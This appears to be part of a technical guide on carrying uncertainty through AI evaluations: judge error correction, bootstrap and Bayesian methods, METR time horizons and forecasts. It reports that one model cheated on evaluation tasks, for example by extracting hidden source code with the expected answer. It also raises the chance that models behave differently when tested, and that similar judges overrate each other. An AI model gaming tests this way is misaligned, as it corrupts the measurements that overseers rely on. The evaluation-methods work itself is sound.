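Here V₂ is the variance the later estimate would have if the earlier one were exact, V₁ is the variance of the earlier estimate, and D is the change in the later estimate per unit change in the earlier one. If the two stages share some data, the formula also needs a covariance term. For the laboratory, V₂ is 1.9 squared percentage points, and the uncertainty in the judge's two error rates adds 3.7. Murphy and Topel (2002), a republication of the paper, describes two published examples in which the correction greatly affected the tests.

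Labels from an AI system can bias a later estimate. In the classic problem, all the generated values depend on one estimated parameter, so the later estimate becomes more variable but isn't pushed in a particular direction. A classifier can make a separate mistake on each case, and *Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning* (Battaglia, Christensen and colleagues, 2024) shows that these mistakes shift the later estimate. When the labelling error is about the same size as the sampling error, the usual interval has the right width but the wrong centre. In one application, a language-model classifier marked job advertisements as remote or not, and the researchers related these labels to wages within each occupation. The classifier was highly accurate, yet most of the uncorrected estimates fell outside the corrected confidence intervals.

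The laboratory would see this if it compared user ratings of deceptive and honest conversations. Only 62% of flagged transcripts are deceptive, and 2% of unflagged ones are too. If deception lowers ratings by 10 points on average, and the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the ratings, flagged transcripts will score only about 6 points lower than unflagged ones.

Carrying uncertainty forward therefore doesn't remove bias by itself. The chain also needs a correction stage, such as the Rogan-Gladen formula for labels or SIMEX for inputs with random noise. Without one, even the best method in this section gives an interval for the wrong quantity.

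### The delta method

The laboratory's interval of 4.7% to 14.0% comes from the delta method, which applies the law of propagation to estimates. The method is quick and shows which input contributes most to the error. The usual interval is valid only when the errors are small and the result is roughly normally distributed.

Suppose the same judge flags 6% of 1,000 transcripts from another of the laboratory's models. The corrected rate is 0.01/0.75, or 1.3%, with a standard error of 2.3 percentage points. The delta method gives an interval of −3.1% to 5.8%, although a rate of deception can't be negative. The first model didn't have this problem because its estimate was almost four standard errors above zero.

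The usual practice of replacing negative values with zero can bias estimates upward. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) tested the same correction in simulated surveys with imperfect antibody tests. When the true rate was at most 5% and the specificity at most 95%, the average estimate was too high, largely because the method replaced negative estimates with zero. The 95% intervals were also less reliable near the limits of the possible range. With a true rate of 1% and a specificity of 99%, they contained the true rate only 90% or 91% of the time in some settings.

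### Resampling and simulation

The bootstrap estimates the uncertainty in the final figure by repeating the whole calculation on resampled data. An evaluator draws cases from the original data at random, with replacement, until the new data set is as large as the old one. Some cases appear more than once and others not at all. The evaluator then reruns every stage, measuring the error rates on the resampled calibration set, calculating the flagged rate on the resampled transcripts, and using the error rates to correct it. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results is the interval. In *Generated Regressors*, the economist Bellemare describes bootstrapping the whole procedure as a commonly accepted and relatively easy remedy. The laboratory can reuse the judge's stored verdicts, so it wouldn't have to call the judge again.

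The units that the evaluator resamples must be independent. If the 1,000 scenarios are 20 variations on each of 50 ideas, the evaluator should draw 50 ideas at a time and keep all the variations on each. If results for variations on the same idea have a correlation of 0.1, the standard error of the first model's flagged rate is 1.75 points, whereas resampling single transcripts would give about 1.03.

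*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied this to a real judge. GPT-5.4 classified 65,704 pairs of comments, drawn from 82 scientific papers, as similar or not. The two comments in each pair came from different reviewers of the same paper. On 164 pairs with trusted labels, GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. In each of 10,000 rounds, the researchers resampled whole papers, drew a new sensitivity and specificity from binomial distributions, and applied the Rogan-Gladen formula. The method carries both sampling error and calibration error into the interval, but it assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for all pairs, as the paper acknowledges.

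Drawing error rates in this way can make the interval too narrow when the judge makes no mistakes on the calibration set. If GPT-5.4 had recognised all 94 dissimilar pairs, every round would have used a specificity of exactly 1, even though, by the 3/n rule, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3%. Ordinary bootstrap intervals can also be too narrow when the judge makes some mistakes. In simulations with 371 people tested, *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020) found that their coverage could drop to about 90% at a true rate of 5%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* warns against using bootstrap intervals for evaluations with fewer than 100 items.

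In Monte Carlo simulation, the evaluator chooses a distribution for each input, draws one value from each, runs the calculation and repeats this many times. Because the distributions don't have to come from raw data, the inputs can include a published error rate or a forecast of next month's traffic. The laboratory could include its extra 2.0 points of variation between judges and wordings as one more random draw. When inputs tend to be wrong together, the evaluator has to specify their correlation and draw their values accordingly.

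For the model with 6% of its transcripts flagged, the laboratory could draw the flagged rate, the sensitivity and the specificity from binomial distributions centred on the observed values. The middle 95% of the corrected rates would run from about −3.5% to 5.4%. The simulation reproduces the lopsided shape that the delta method misses, but about a quarter of the draws are negative. To exclude impossible values, the evaluator has to restrict the rate to between 0 and 100% in the statistical model that generates the draws.

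### Multiple imputation

Multiple imputation treats the true labels as missing data. The statistician Donald Rubin developed it for surveys in which some people leave questions unanswered. The laboratory would first draw a plausible sensitivity, specificity and true rate. From these it would calculate each transcript's probability of being deceptive, given the judge's verdict, and draw a label for the transcript with that probability. This gives one completed data set, which the laboratory can analyse as if the labels were real. It repeats the process M times, averages the M estimates and combines their variances by Rubin's rule:

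T = W + (1 + 1/M)B.

W is the average squared standard error within the completed data sets, B is the variance of the estimates between them, and T is the total variance. At a rate of 9.3%, the standard error within a data set of 1,000 transcripts is 0.92 points. If 20 data sets gave estimates with a standard deviation of 2.13 points, the total standard error would be √(0.92² + 1.05 × 2.13²), or 2.37 points, which matches the delta method's result.

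Other people can then analyse the completed data sets with ordinary software and still get valid standard errors. But the laboratory has to draw new error rates for every data set, since keeping them fixed would repeat the original mistake of treating them as known exactly. The imputation also has to use every variable that later analyses will study. If it ignores conversation length, for example, the imputed labels will understate any real link between length and deception.

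### One joint model

A joint Bayesian model describes all the stages at once. For the model with 6% of transcripts flagged, it has three lines, in which ~ means "follows the distribution":

80 ~ Binomial(100, q₁)

190 ~ Binomial(200, q₀)

60 ~ Binomial(1,000, θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)).

The data are the counts of deceptive transcripts that the judge flagged in calibration, honest ones it cleared, and transcripts it flagged from the new model. The evaluator also has to give each of the three unknowns a prior distribution, which expresses what values are plausible before seeing the data. Bayes' theorem then gives the posterior distribution, which is the distribution of the unknowns given the data. If all three priors are uniform from 0 to 1, the posterior median for the rate of deception is about 2.0%, with a 95% interval of 0.1% to 5.3%. The rate cannot be negative because its prior gives negative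 values no probability.

The lower end of 0.1% would be above zero whatever the data showed, so it isn't evidence that the model sometimes deceives users. A uniform prior gives zero probability to a rate of exactly 0%, and an interval that leaves out 2.5% at each end can never include 0%. The prior also affects the rest of the result when the data are weak. With a prior that favours low rates and has a mean of 5%, the median falls to about 1.6% and the upper limit to 4.8%. The laboratory should report results for several reasonable priors.

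A joint model also uses data from later stages to revise estimates from earlier ones. A flagged rate as low as 6% in the 1,000 transcripts suggests a high specificity, so the model raises its average estimate of specificity from about 94.6% to 95.3%, even though those transcripts have no trusted labels. If every part of the model is correct, this makes the best use of the data.

### When feedback does harm

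If a later stage is wrong, feedback spreads the error to stages that were right. Suppose the laboratory analyses its first model, with 12% of transcripts flagged, together with a third model, with only 3% flagged. The joint model assumes that the judge has the same specificity for both. At a specificity of 95%, the judge would be expected to flag at least 5% of transcripts, so the joint model raises its estimate of specificity to about 96.6%. This raises the first model's estimated rate of deception from about 9% to about 11% and reduces its standard error from 2.4 to about 1.7 points. But perhaps the third model writes more plainly, and the judge makes fewer mistakes on it. In that case, the joint analysis has made the estimate for the first model less accurate, even though its standard error is smaller.

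Statisticians call each part of such a model, with its own data, a module. Let φ stand for the judge's error rates, X for the calibration set, ζ for the rates of deception and Y for the judge's flags. The joint posterior is

p(ζ | Y, φ) × p(φ | X, Y).

A cut model replaces it with

p(ζ | Y, φ) × p(φ | X).

In the cut model, the error rates depend only on the calibration set, so the flags can no longer change them. To fit the model, the evaluator draws a pair of error rates from the calibration results, estimates the rates of deception as if that pair were exact, draws one set of plausible deception rates from that estimate, and repeats. The repeated draws carry uncertainty about the error rates into the final figure. Jacob, Murray and colleagues (2017), in *Better together?*, call this a probabilistic version of the two-step approach. They give the example of drug research, where scientists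 generally understand what the body does to a drug better than what the drug does to the body, and therefore fit the better-understood part separately.

*Bayesian inference for misspecified generative models* (Nott, Drovandi and Frazier, 2023) demonstrates the harm in a simulation with 100 groups of 10 observations. The model assumed that the group averages followed a normal distribution with a variance of 2, but the researchers set one group's average to 10, about seven standard deviations from the centre. In 100 repetitions, this outlier distorted the joint model's estimate of the spread within that group, although the assumption about spread was correct. The cut model estimated the spread much more accurately.

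Cutting also has drawbacks. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) states that the result "is not Bayesian inference", because the later data don't inform the shared parameter. In practice, cutting discards information. If the laboratory had only 20 labelled honest transcripts, it could learn a good deal about the judge's specificity from the flags on 1,000 new transcripts, even if the assumption of equal error rates were slightly wrong. Cutting reduces the risk of bias but increases random error. It can also be slow in complex models, since the evaluator may have to refit the later stage for every draw.

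Semi-modular inference is a compromise that estimates the shared parameter with the later stage's likelihood raised to a power between 0 (the cut model) and 1 (the joint model). Nott and colleagues regard the choice of power as an open question. They list two common guides: checking whether the modules conflict, and comparing how well different powers predict new data.

Cutting seems the better default for a judge's error rates, since these often differ between the models under evaluation. The laboratory can also fit both versions and compare them. For the model with 6% of transcripts flagged, cutting lowers the upper limit only from 5.3% to 5.0%, so the choice hardly matters. If the two results differ widely, as with the third model, that is a reason to get trusted labels for the new transcripts. Cutting doesn't protect against mistakes in the calibration set. *Posterior risk of modular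 and semi-modular Bayesian inference* (2023), like most work on the method, assumes that only the later module is wrong.

### HiBayES and small evaluations

In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present the UK AI Security Institute's software package for fitting Bayesian models to evaluation results. They designed it for nested data, in which repeated attempts belong to questions, questions to benchmarks and benchmarks to wider domains. They recommend it especially for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, which they expect to become common because one agent task can cost hundreds of dollars.

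The package handles small samples by partial pooling, which pulls each group's estimate towards the average of related groups. In the simplest case, a group keeps a fraction

σ²/(σ² + s²)

of its distance from that average, where σ is the standard deviation between groups and s is the group's own standard error. Groups with few data have a large s and move furthest.

In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. The simple average over all answers is about 78%, because most of the questions were about reasoning. HiBayES puts overall performance halfway between the two domains. The two figures estimate different quantities, because the simple average weights questions equally and HiBayES weights domains equally. Luettgau and colleagues say that the simple average overestimates performance, but the evaluator should choose which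 quantity to estimate before fitting a model.

Another example used GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents. Each model attempted each task ten times, and on most tasks it succeeded every time or never. An ordinary binomial model fits such results badly. A beta-binomial model, which gives each set of attempts its own success probability, predicted them better. The package also estimated how much extra reasoning effort helped at each difficulty level. For OpenAI's o1 model, the benefit was clear on easy and medium tasks but not on hard ones.

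These examples don't show that the method works with fewer than 20 data points. The GAIA data contain 11,650 observations, and the smallest of the other benchmarks has 257 questions. Luettgau and colleagues report no coverage tests. The priors would also matter much more in a small evaluation. In the Claude example, the prior for σ favours values around 0.1 or less on the log-odds scale. If σ were 0.1, the model would pull the estimate for a domain with 20 answers and a score near 50% about 95% of the way to the overall average.

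Their rule for declaring two models equivalent is also risky with little data. It applies when one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. An interval of 30% to 70% from 20 questions contains one of 58% to 62% from 2,000 questions, so the rule would call the models equivalent even though the smaller evaluation is compatible with a large difference. The examples also don't model a judge's mistakes, so an evaluator who uses a judge would have to add a labelling stage like the one in the joint model above.

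### Ranges and probability boxes

All these methods need a distribution for every uncertain input, but sometimes an evaluator can defend only a range. Suppose the laboratory is confident that the judge's specificity on its first model is between 0.94 and 0.96 and its sensitivity between 0.70 and 0.90, but doesn't know which values are more likely. With 12% of transcripts flagged, the corrected rate is lowest, at 7.1%, when specificity is 0.94 and sensitivity is 0.90. It is highest, at 12.1%, when specificity is 0.96 and sensitivity is 0.70. These limits account for uncertainty in the judge's error rates but not for sampling error.

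Calculating the ranges of the numerator and denominator separately would give 7.0% to 12.5%. This range is wider than necessary because the specificity appears in both, and calculating them separately allows it to have a different value in each.

Ranges also help when nobody knows how errors are related. Suppose two judges each miss 20% of deceptive transcripts. If their errors are independent, 4% of deceptive transcripts are missed by both. Without that assumption, the share could be anything from 0%, if they never miss the same transcript, to 20%, if they always do. In general, if two events have probabilities a and b, the probability that both happen lies between max(0, a + b − 1) and min(a, b).

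A probability box, or p-box, combines ranges with distributions. It consists of two cumulative probability curves that bound the unknown true curve. Suppose the laboratory has distributions for the flagged rate and the specificity, but only a range of 0.70 to 0.90 for the sensitivity. The distribution of the corrected rate is centred on 8.2% if the sensitivity is 0.90 and on 10.8% if it is 0.70. The probability that the true rate exceeds 10% is then between about 20% and 61%. A Monte Carlo simulation that treated all sensitivities in the range as equally likely would give a single probability in between, but only by relying on an assumption the laboratory can't defend. P-boxes are often too wide to settle a decision, in which case the evaluator needs better evidence about the inputs.

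### Choosing a method

The delta method is good enough for the laboratory's first model, but the model with 6% of transcripts flagged needs a method that excludes negative rates. An evaluator can also mix methods, for example by bootstrapping the stages that have raw data and simulating the others.

| Method | When to use it | What it assumes | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta method | Small errors and an estimate well away from 0% and 100% | A nearly straight formula; correct covariances | Can give impossible values |
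| Bootstrap | Raw data from every stage and many independent units | The resampled units are independent | Unreliable with few cases or no observed mistakes |
| Monte Carlo simulation | Some inputs come from published figures or expert judgement | The right distribution for each input and the right correlations | Can give impossible values unless the model excludes them |
| Multiple imputation | Several people will analyse the same uncertain labels | An imputation model that includes every variable they study | Many data sets to create and analyse |
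| Joint Bayesian model | Few data, nested data, or rates near 0% or 100% | Every stage's model is right; reasonable priors | One wrong stage can distort the others |
| Cut model | A trusted early stage and a doubtful later one | The early stage is right | Discards information; can be slow |
| Intervals and p-boxes | Only ranges are available, or the dependence is unknown | The ranges contain the true values | Results may be too wide to use |

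## A worked case: from task results to a time horizon and a forecast

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures their capability by time horizon, and outsiders can check each stage of the measurement because the data and analysis code are public. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that it completes with a stated probability. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff choose tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimate how long a human expert would need for each. They run the model on every task several times, decide which runs succeeded, and fit a curve that relates success to task length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. Forecasters then fit a trend to the horizons of successive models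 and extend it.

A two-hour horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, measured by how long they take a skilled person who is new to the project. Someone who already knows the code would need less time. The horizon doesn't mean that the model can work unattended for two hours, and models usually finish several times faster than people do.

### The curve and its interval

METR models the chance of success as

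P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t)),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the curve from educational testing, with log h as the capability and log t as the difficulty. Setting P to 0.8 and solving for t gives

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

With β = 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, so its β is about 0.6.

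In a March 2026 technical note, METR explained the fitting and estimated the size of most of the errors. The software fits each model separately, finding the h and β that make the observed results most probable. The suite has about 230 tasks in roughly 80 families of similar tasks. Each task has a weight of 1/√(family size), which keeps large families from dominating. The interval comes from a hierarchical bootstrap. Each round resamples families, then tasks within those families, then attempts within those tasks, and refits the curve.

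*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. The interval accounts for the choice of tasks and for chance in single attempts. It doesn't account for errors in the human times, the type of curve or the scoring rule, because the calculation holds these fixed.

### Choosing the tasks

METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of 2 in either direction. The shortest task is one second long and the longest is between 20 and 30 hours. The best models now fail few of the tasks, and without failures on long tasks, the data hardly determine where the curve crosses 50%.

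Task length also predicts success only loosely. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the first version of the suite. It succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that were 90 minutes to three hours long, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A suite with a different selection of two-hour tasks could easily have given a different horizon.

METR tested this sensitivity by leaving out the 34 tasks whose descriptions are public. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5–10%, but that of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The main cause was RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research problems. On four of them, the earlier Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0–50% of attempts and Opus 4.6 in 86–100%. Training on the public tasks could explain the jump, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. METR thinks the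 scores are legitimate because Opus 4.6 also does well on other optimisation problems. If so, its horizon depends heavily on how many optimisation problems the suite contains.

### Estimating how long the tasks take

Where possible, METR measures a task's length by paying skilled people to do it and taking the geometric mean of the successful times. When METR introduced version 1.1 of its suite in January 2026, it had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the other lengths were estimates. According to the March note's calculations from tasks with more than one source of timing, 80% of single human attempts are within a factor of about 3 of the true length, and 80% of estimates are within a factor of about 4. A task labelled as eight hours could therefore easily take two hours.

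Noise of this kind makes the fitted curve too flat. Some tasks labelled long are really shorter and some labelled short are really longer, so the model passes more of the "long" tasks and fails more of the "short" ones than it would if the labels were accurate. A flatter curve drops to 80% at a shorter task length, which biases the 80% horizon downwards. The effect on the 50% horizon depends on where that horizon falls in the suite's range of task lengths. If it is near the top, most of the data come from shorter tasks, and flattening the curve around those data moves the 50% crossing to a longer task length.

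Suppose a model's true curve has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6, which gives a 70% success rate on three-hour tasks. If noise lowers the fitted β to 0.5 but leaves the success rate at three hours unchanged, the 50% horizon rises from 12 hours to almost 16, while the 80% horizon falls from 71 minutes to 59.

### SIMEX

SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate", estimates such a bias by deliberately adding more noise. METR first estimated how much noise the task lengths already contained. It then multiplied the lengths by random factors whose variance, on a log scale, was λ times the variance of the existing noise. For each value of λ, it created 200 data sets and refitted the curve to each. The 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 rose as λ increased, and METR described the rise by

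horizon with added noise / observed horizon = exp(cλ).

The observed data correspond to λ = 0. Data without noise would correspond to λ = −1, because we would have to subtract the existing noise. Extending the trend to that point multiplies the observed horizon by exp(−c), about 0.64 for Opus 4.6. The correction lowers its 50% horizon from 12 hours to about 7.6 hours and raises its 80% horizon by 9%, to 1 hour 16 minutes.

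No data exist for negative values of λ, so SIMEX has to assume, with no way to check, that the trend continues there. The trend is also noisy. When METR added as much noise as the data already contained, the 95% range of results ran from no change to a 150% increase. The method also needs an accurate estimate of the existing noise. If the noise variance were half of METR's estimate, the corrected horizon would be about 9.6 hours. SIMEX removes only random errors. If METR had overestimated the length of every long task, adding random noise would not reveal the mistake. METR cannot rule out any reduction between 0% and 60%.

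A cruder check is to cap all task lengths at eight hours. This lowers the 50% horizons of recent models by 10–15%.

### The shape of the curve

The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. In the likelihood calculation, a failure where the curve predicted 99.9% success counts ten times as heavily as one where it predicted 50%. A few such failures therefore flatten the whole fitted curve. METR showed this by changing all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The model's estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better than the real ones.

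METR also tried about ten other ways to fit the data, including curves that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks and smooth curves with no fixed formula. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. A logistic curve with the same β for every model best predicted results on task families left out of the fit, and it puts Opus 4.6 at a little over 8 hours. METR's original software also contained a mistake, a penalty term that flattened all the curves. Correcting it in March 2026 reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

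These corrections overlap, so an evaluator should not multiply them. Applying both a 35% cut for the curve and a 36% cut for noise would reduce 12 hours to 5, but both cuts correct a curve that is too flat. When METR applied SIMEX to the version with a common β, the horizon fell by only 6%, to 7 hours 51 minutes.

### Deciding what counts as a success

For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the scoring rule mattered more than all of this. METR (2026) evaluated the model in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

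| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, whereas the choice of tasks changes the estimate by a factor of about 2 in either direction. The treatment of cheating has such a large effect because the cheating affected long tasks, for which there is little other data. Discarding those attempts left several informative long tasks with no results.

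The rules also measure different things. Counting cheating as success measures how well the model can obtain a passing score, while counting it as failure measures how often the model solves tasks as intended. The second rule probably understates the model's capability, because it might have been able to solve some of those tasks without cheating. Discarding the cheating attempts would give a fair estimate only if, among tasks of the same length, the model cheated equally often on those it could solve and those it couldn't, which seems unlikely.

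All three figures depend on METR finding the cheating. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff look for others by hand, and reviewers then check the flagged runs. A cheating attempt that nobody notices stays in the data as a success.

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, but it relied mainly on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and only a little on the time horizon.

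### METR and its critics

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are contrived and that the human times come from a very small and biased sample of people. He concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. METR's staff accept much of the criticism that the estimates are imprecise. One of the original study's main authors, replying to common misreadings on METR's behalf, says he has no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. METR adds in its March note that most reasonable changes to the analysis leave the results inside the published intervals, which it calls very wide.

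That defence is correct for the changes METR tried, but an estimate can be biased even when the alternatives fall within its interval. Most of the alternatives lower the 50% horizons of recent models, so 12 hours is probably too high as a best estimate for Opus 4.6, even though 7.6 hours is within the interval. The defence also doesn't extend to scoring, because counting cheating as success gives GPT-5.6 Sol a horizon almost seven times the upper limit under the standard rule.

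The reply argues that the rate of growth matters more than the horizon of any one model. That rate is less sensitive to many of the errors.

### Errors that cancel in the trend

If horizons double every D days, the logarithm of the horizon plotted against release date is a straight line. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor k moves the line up or down without changing its slope, so the doubling time stays the same. The date at which the line reaches a given horizon moves by D × log₂ k days.

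ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human task times through METR's analysis, which widened the intervals around the time horizons by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change all horizons by a factor of 2.3. With a doubling time of 131 days, that would shift forecast dates by about five months. Accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28–47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

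Errors that grow with task length affect recent models more than old ones, so they don't cancel. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and 35 months later Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours. Between these two points, the horizon doubles every 4.6 months. If the correct figure for Opus 4.6 is 7.6 hours, the doubling time becomes 5.0 months. The change is small because the two models are more than seven doublings apart. Over a single year with three doublings, the same correction would lengthen the doubling time from 4.0 to 5.1 months. Claims that progress has recently accelerated are therefore much more sensitive to such errors than the long-run trend is. METR concedes in its reply that systematic errors in the length of long tasks, most of which lack human times, could distort its estimate of the acceleration in 2025.

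Changing the task suite had a larger effect. When METR moved to version 1.1, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. METR attributes the faster trend to new tasks with a slightly different mix of difficulty.

ErnestScribbler identifies another possible bias that can't be tested with the public data. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, their times would make those tasks look too short. The estimated horizons of recent models would then be too low, and real growth would be faster than measured growth.

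The same proportional increase in human time may also not always mean the same increase in difficulty for AI systems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate the shape of the relationship between human time and difficulty for AI. Difficulty hardly increased between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Horizons crossed this range between GPT-4 and the first reasoning models, so part of their fast growth in that period may come from the uneven scale.

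### From a doubling time to a date

A common milestone is a horizon of 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. Reaching it takes 3.8 doublings from 12 hours, or 4.5 from 7.6 hours. The table extends the trend from the release of Opus 4.6, using doubling times that METR calculated for three periods.

| Doubling time | Starting at 12 hours | Starting at 7.6 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days (since 2024) | January 2027 | March 2027 |
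| 131 days (since 2023) | June 2027 | September 2027 |
| 196 days (since 2019) | February 2028 | June 2028 |

The SIMEX correction delays the forecast date by two to four months, whereas the choice of period changes it by more than a year. METR's original extrapolation used the trend up to early 2025 and gave a date of 2030.

All these dates assume that growth stays exponential. Faster-than-exponential growth could fit the past data about as well and reach the milestone sooner. METR's reply cites a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which one parameter controls how quickly successive doublings get easier. The available data constrain its value only weakly, and changing it alone can move the arrival of the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050. Measuring today's horizons more accurately would not narrow that range much.

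Growth rates can also change after a forecast is made. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express, 2026), METR found that Anthropic's scores on a general capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The index is not a time horizon, but if growth in time horizons sped up similarly, every date in the table would be too late.

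### Checking forecasts against results

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a METR researcher's forecast of the highest measured 50% horizon at the end of 2026. The best model at the time, Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She chose a median of 24 hours to allow for faster recent growth, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. Within weeks the forecast looked too low, because Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had already reached about 12 hours.

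Her range was narrow for such a noisy measurement. If the error is roughly normal on a log scale, the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 alone implies a middle 60% spanning a factor of three, while hers spanned a factor of 2.7. Models measured on the same tasks share some of that error, but she still allowed little for uncertainty about growth.

The old suite can't show how accurate her forecast was, because METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In September, METR (2026) based its capability testing of Claude Opus 5.5 on five selected tasks. In November it published an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks.

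Some forecasts add further stages. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), an essay on Ramez Naam's website, examines a chain that starts from a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a summary of many benchmarks. The next stage converts the score into an 80% horizon, using the rule of thumb that about five points correspond to one doubling of the horizon. The last stage treats that horizon as the length of real research tasks the model can do. Using internal data from OpenAI and Google, the essay estimates that models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which would make the forecasts 33 and 41 times too high.

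Part of the gap comes from comparing specialists' hours with those of the people METR timed on its tasks. The essay acknowledges that specialists can be up to ten times as fast, which would still leave a factor of three or four. The essay also adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, so the result depends partly on the essay's own assumptions.

According to the essay, OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied, but growth looks faster with a 50% horizon. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve to each month's pair of figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, or one doubling every five months. The 80% horizon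 on the same curves rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, because the October curve is flatter. Two points per curve are very little data, and the 80% figures are extrapolated far below the range of those tasks, but the calculation shows that progress can look fast or slow depending on whether 50% or 80% is used.

A single horizon also hides large differences between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models. Work that requires judgement may be harder still. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations for its November update, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

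## Allowing for shared errors and for models that recognise tests

The laboratory's latest interval for its model's rate of deception, 3.3% to 15.4%, covers random error, the judge's measured mistakes and the choice of judge and wording. It does not account for mistakes shared by several stages of the chain, or for the possibility that the model behaves differently in tests than in ordinary use. Collecting more transcripts of the same kind would not reveal either problem.

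### Related models in several roles

One language model writes the laboratory's scenarios and another judges the transcripts. If the two are related, they may have the same blind spots. Suppose half of the deception in real conversations is plain, such as a false statement about a price, and half is subtle, such as a misleading omission. The first model rarely sets up situations that invite subtle deception, so subtle cases occur in the tests at only a fifth of their real frequency. The judge catches 90% of plain cases but only 30% of subtle ones.

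On real conversations, the judge's sensitivity would be 0.60. In the tests, plain cases outnumber subtle ones by five to one, so its sensitivity is (5 × 0.90 + 0.30)/6, or 0.80, the figure the laboratory measured. The Rogan-Gladen correction then gives the right rate for the test transcripts. But those transcripts contain only 60% as much deception as real conversations, so a rate of 9.3% in the tests would mean 15.5% in deployment. Scenarios from people or from real use could reveal this difference, but a calibration set from the test scenarios can't, and a related model that summarises the results probably won't.

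Judges also tend to give higher marks to models that resemble them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine judges mark other models' free-text answers to exam questions. They measured similarity by how often two models gave the same answers, beyond the agreement expected by chance given their accuracy. After controlling for accuracy, they found a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 between a model's similarity to the judge and the marks it received. One Qwen judge marked a smaller Qwen model correct on 71% of questions and Llama 3.1 70B correct on 67%, although Llama scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and the smaller Qwen model scored 41%.

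Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that judges without an answer key overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company. This happened because such a judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake itself.

### What a panel of judges is worth

Suppose that M judges label the same transcript and the laboratory averages their verdicts. Each judge's error has a variance of σ², and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ. The law of propagation gives M variance terms and M(M − 1) covariance terms, so the average has a variance of

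[Mσ² + M(M − 1)ρσ²]/M² = σ²[1 + (M − 1)ρ]/M.

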